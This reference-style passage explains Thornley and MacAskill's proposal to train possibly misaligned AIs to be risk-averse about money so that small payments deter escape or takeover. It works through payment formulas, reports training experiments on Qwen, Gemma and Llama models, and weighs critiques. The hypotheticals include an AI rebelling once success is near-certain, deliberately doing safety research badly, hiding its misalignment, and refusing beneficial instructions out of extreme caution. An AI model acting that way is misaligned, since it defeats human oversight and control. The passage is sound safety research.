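The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill make the most developed safety proposal based on CARA in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They consider the possibility that a future AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If the AI can achieve those goals only by escaping human control, it has little to lose by trying. Developers could give it something to lose by paying it for its work and letting it spend the money largely as it likes.

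If a risk-neutral AI thought it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, its developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to dissuade it from trying, and it might not believe the offer. Thornley and MacAskill therefore want companies to train AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. In most of the earlier experiments, the agents were instead risk-averse about their training reward.

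In their main example, an AI with α = 0.01 thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it unlimited resources and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay. The pay x that makes it cooperate is:

x > (1/α) × ln(p / (p − s))

Here p is the chance of payment and s is the chance of a successful rebellion. The result is just over $393, so an offer of $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year, this equals about 10 cents a day. For an AI that produces 100 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) per second, that is around a thousandth of what leading companies charge for that much output from their best models.

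The AI's trust that it will be paid affects the price less than one might expect. If it were 99% sure of being paid, $71 would be enough, and if it were only 50.1% sure, it would take about $622. But no offer will work if the AI thinks a successful rebellion is at least as likely as payment.

Small payments could also persuade a misaligned AI to work honestly on safety research that would reduce its chances of taking over, which it might otherwise deliberately do badly. If a task lowered those chances from 50% to 49%, a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe to do it, while the CARA AI would want $1.99. Developers could promise a bonus for work that people can't yet evaluate, and pay it once they can. In the main example, an AI that had to wait five years for its payment would want $633 instead of $394.

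The value of α doesn't need to be exact, but it can be too high. At α = 0.1, an AI would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of getting its pay, however large. α can be much lower than 0.01. At α = 0.000001, the AI is close to risk-neutral about a few thousand dollars, and the price of cooperation in the main example is $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill think that could still be worth paying for very capable work.

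An AI that is cautious with its own money need not be cautious with its user's. Hedge funds pay risk-averse traders in ways that encourage them to make nearly risk-neutral decisions with the fund's money, and developers could pay AIs in the same way. The AI's own risk attitude would then be separate from its user's, whereas a CPT agent built to mirror its user would adopt the user's attitude as its own.

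### The same offer to a CPT agent

Thornley and MacAskill don't work through their example for CPT, so the figures here are this reference's calculations with the 1992 parameters. The first CPT column treats the AI's present position, with no pay, as zero. The second assumes the AI already counts its promised pay as its own, so a failed rebellion or a broken promise is a loss. Percentages are shares of everything the AI could take.

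| Choice | Risk-neutral | CPT, failure counts as zero | CPT, failure counts as a loss | CARA (α = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% chance of pay, or 50% chance of everything | 98.0% | 98.6% | 97.9% | $394 |
| Certain pay, or 50% chance of everything | 50% | 37.4% | 26.7% | $70 |
| Certain pay, or 1% chance of everything | 1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | $1.01 |

In the first case, the CPT agent costs slightly more than the risk-neutral one. The weighting curve is flat in the middle, so the extra percentage point in the chance of payment counts for only about half a point. Treating failure as a loss hardly helps, because a broken promise then counts as a loss too and is almost as likely as failure.

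CPT lowers the payment needed to keep an AI from rebelling when the payment is certain and rebellion has a 50% chance of success, especially if the AI has come to regard the payment as its own. But the AI would still require more than a quarter of the universe, which is too much. When rebellion is unlikely to succeed, CPT makes the problem worse. A 1% chance of taking over appeals more to a CPT agent than to a risk-neutral one, even if failure counts as a loss.

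A real penalty for failure would deter a CPT agent only if it were enormous. If people paid the agent nothing, they would have to threaten it with a loss of 36% of everything to stop it from taking a 50% chance of gaining everything. Loss aversion does lower the required penalty, since a risk-neutral agent would have to face a loss as large as the prize, but nobody could take even 36% of everything from an AI that has hardly anything.

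These prices are so high because CPT's value function is unbounded. If the prize grows a millionfold, so does the necessary pay. CVaR and the pessimistic curve have the same problem, because the third condition for coherence requires values to grow in proportion to the stakes. In the main example, the pessimistic agent would want 97.2% of everything. An agent that considered only its worst 10% of cases would be indifferent between pay and rebellion, since both could leave it with nothing. If the pay were reliable, it would accept any amount over a rebellion with at least a 10% chance of failure. But if the chance of failure fell to 5%, it would want half of everything, while the CARA agent would want about $300.

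A designer could also give CPT an upper limit. Suppose a gain of x dollars has value 1 − e^(−0.01x), a loss of x dollars has value −2.25(1 − e^(−0.01x)), and the weighting curves stay the same. In the main example, this agent would cooperate for $442, almost as little as the CARA agent, so most of the saving comes from the upper limit and not from the other differences between CARA and CPT.

Higher expectations alone could still make the bounded CPT agent expensive and dangerous, because it judges outcomes against a reference point. If that point were its present wealth, it would take a certain payment of $55 over a 50% chance of everything. If it believed it was owed $1,000, it would hold out for $969, because any lower offer would leave it more than $31 short, and it would rather gamble on rebellion than accept that loss. If it thought it was owed $1 million, it would demand all but $31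 of that.

### Why they chose CARA

Thornley and MacAskill give four reasons for preferring CARA to other kinds of risk aversion, and the upper limit is the first. They compare CARA with rank-dependent utility theory, the family that includes Buchak's theory and is the source of CPT's cumulative weights.

Their second reason is that a CARA agent makes the same choices at any level of wealth. Under many other utility curves, agents become bolder as they grow richer, so an AI that saved its wages might become more inclined to rebel. CPT with a fixed reference point has the opposite problem, since a loss can make the agent bolder. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that CARA describes people badly but think this makes it a better target.

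The third reason is that developers have to know what the right choice is to train an AI to make it. Under most theories, that depends on how much the AI thinks it owns, what it expects to earn, and whether it counts the earnings of other copies of itself. None of this matters under CARA, as long as those other resources don't depend on how the gamble turns out. With CPT, developers would also need to know the AI's reference point, which they can't observe in a language model.

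The last reason is that a CARA agent's caution is stable. The agent maximizes expected utility, so the usual money pumps don't work on it, and it has no reason to rewrite itself to avoid them. If it refuses one bet, it also refuses any number of independent repetitions of that bet, so considering many gambles at once doesn't make it less cautious. In contrast, the CPT agent that refused a single favorable coin flip would accept 100 of them together, so many copies of that agent might agree to behave almost like risk-neutral agents.

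To keep that stability, the agent has to pass up very good bets. With α = 0.01, it would turn down all 100 coin flips, although together they would almost certainly make money. It would also prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. Thornley and MacAskill agree that this seems unwise but see nothing in it that would lead a reflective agent to change its preferences. They may be right about money pumps, but an AI that learned its values from human writing could also reject a preference because it looks absurd.

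### Training a model to be risk-averse

One way to train such preferences is to offer an AI real gambles, reward it for the choices a CARA agent would make, and let it spend its winnings. Thornley and MacAskill also propose adding payments to ordinary training. Each time the AI earns a reward r, it receives:

payment = (1/α) × ln(1 / (1 − βr × e^(αA)))

Here A is what the AI already has and β is a small number that sets the size of the payments. This version leaves out discounting over time. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, an AI that starts with nothing gets $10.54 for its first point of reward, $11.78 for its second and $13.35 for its third. The payments grow fast enough that each one adds 0.1 to the AI's utility. Training the AI to earn more reward then also trains it to act as though it were maximizing CARA utility. The method has no effect on risk attitudes if a task has only two possible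 scores, because every agent then prefers whichever option is more likely to get the higher score.

They expect risk aversion to be easier to instill than obedience, because it is a simple pattern and compatible with many different goals. An AI that cared only about making paperclips could still be safe to deal with, as long as it cared about them in a way that made it risk-averse in dollars. But the gamble that matters is enormous, and developers can train AIs only on small ones.

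In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution carries over from small stakes to huge ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it hypothetical gambles with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. In each, a "cooperate" option gave a better chance of a smaller prize and a "rebel" option had the higher average payoff. Before training, the model cooperated about 2% of the time. This rose to about 70% after training on examples of risk-averse answers, 52% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39% when they adjusted the model's internal activity while it ran.

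These are large changes, but the best models still rebelled in almost a third of cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. In a workshop abstract for *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, the same team reports slightly lower rates for the training methods and finds that adjusting internal activity worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma models but better on Llama.

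Choosing from a menu is also very different from deciding whether to rebel, where nobody lists the options or their probabilities. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to make the preference less dependent on the menu. They described a risk-averse character in eight to thirteen statements, such as that the model is content with enough and computes CARA utility with α = 0.01. They then trained each model to respond as a copy of itself did when shown those statements. The training used open-ended situations, not menus with numerical odds.

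The results varied by model family. Two Gemma models learned the character almost as well as the copies that could see the description, but only after more than about two million tokens of training. Two Qwen models improved early and then stalled. When the researchers changed the test format, for example by hiding the choice inside a larger piece of work, character training instead looked better on Qwen. The best character-trained Qwen models made the CARA choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on menus. On Gemma, the menu-trained models did as well as the character-trained ones or better. The 90% and 95% figures come from the best of twelve versions of the character, so they probably overstate what a developer could expect from a single attempt.

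Some models became too cautious. The larger Gemma model answered without calculating and refused every worthwhile gamble in a test of borderline cases. A statement of identity ("I am risk-averse") was more effective than a procedure, and worked examples often made the results worse. General knowledge scores hardly changed.

The most consistent side effect was that all four models became more inclined to choose immediate rewards over larger, later ones. This matters for the payment scheme because it relies on deferred bonuses for work that people can't yet evaluate. An AI that discounted the future more steeply would want much more than $633 to wait five years.

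The character description also said that the model would rather earn reliable pay than gain more by "risky or unsanctioned means". If such a model refused to rebel, the reason might be its respect for rules rather than its utility curve. That would be a good outcome, but it would not show that risk aversion works as a separate defense.

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that ordinary training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made models more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk. They warn that such training can also discourage worthwhile risks. But the newest models in Mikaelson and colleagues' tests were close to risk-neutral on small even bets, so developers can't rely on ordinary training to provide the caution this proposal needs.

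### Waiting for a better chance

Critics of the proposal worry that a risk-averse AI would only postpone its rebellion. It might take the money while its chances were poor, then rebel once success was nearly certain. This is possible under the formula. An AI with α = 0.01 and guaranteed pay worth $800 would rebel if its chance of success rose above 99.97%. If it were only 95% sure of being paid, that threshold would fall to about 95%.

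Thornley and MacAskill accept that payments won't restrain an AI that is sure it can win. They hope to use the period before that, when AIs can do valuable safety research but still doubt that they could take over. AIs in that period could reveal their own misalignment, look for security flaws and help align their successors. The plan therefore depends on how long the period lasts and whether people use it well.

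### Losing the warning

A bolder AI might rebel early and fail, which would alert everyone to the danger. Some critics think this could reduce overall risk more than deals would, because politicians and the public would take a failed takeover far more seriously than a laboratory's report that an AI had accepted money to admit it was misaligned. Companies might also respond to such admissions by retraining the AI until it stopped making them, which could just teach it to hide its misalignment.

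Defenders of the proposal reply that an AI would try only if it had a real chance of success, so waiting for a failed attempt means accepting that chance. The evidence might also be ambiguous, because people could explain the attempt as a malfunction or one company's mistake. Anyone with access to a risk-averse AI could repeat a simple test by giving it money, telling it to donate to a particular charity, and seeing whether it obeyed. This reply is more convincing about safety than about persuading people of the danger, since an AI that misspends a donation is much less alarming than one that attacks its developers.

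### Refusing to risk a catastrophe

CARA's extreme aversion to large losses creates a different problem if the AI cares about more than money. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. With α = 0.01, it would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a 1-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI with the same attitude to human welfare might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny risk, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate.

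Thornley and MacAskill argue that a CARA agent has less reason to seize power to prevent catastrophes than one might expect, because it values softening a catastrophe almost as much as preventing it. In their example, a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening unless the AI takes over. Rebelling has an even chance of success, so it leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe. Cooperating leaves the full 20%, but in just over half of those cases the AI has its $394 in pay and can make some blue paperclips to offset the harm. At that level of pay, the AI only barely prefers to cooperate.

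The same reasoning limits the AI's disobedience. If the AI is 90% sure that it could receive and spend its pay even in a catastrophe, it will follow instructions that raise the risk of catastrophe up to about tenfold. But when the risk starts out tiny, an instruction could multiply it a thousandfold, and the AI would have to be more than 99.9% sure to comply. Thornley and MacAskill conclude that companies should not combine CARA with the goal of maximizing welfare. They think CARA fits better with following instructions within set limits, since the worst outcome for such an AI would be a serious violation of those limits.

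An outsider could also exploit the fear of large losses. A rival who offers more money has little influence, because the AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 from its developers to any offer it thinks is no more than 50% likely to be honored. Threats are more worrying, because an AI that would pay $540 to remove a 1% chance of losing $1,000 might do a great deal for someone who could plausibly cause that loss. Defenders answer that developers can watch the AI more closely than an outsider can, so they can tie its pay more reliably to its behavior. They add that the AI would have to suspect that any threat was a test. This defense is weaker if the outsider can threaten something much worse than lost wages, because a CARA agent's fear keeps growing with the size of the harm.
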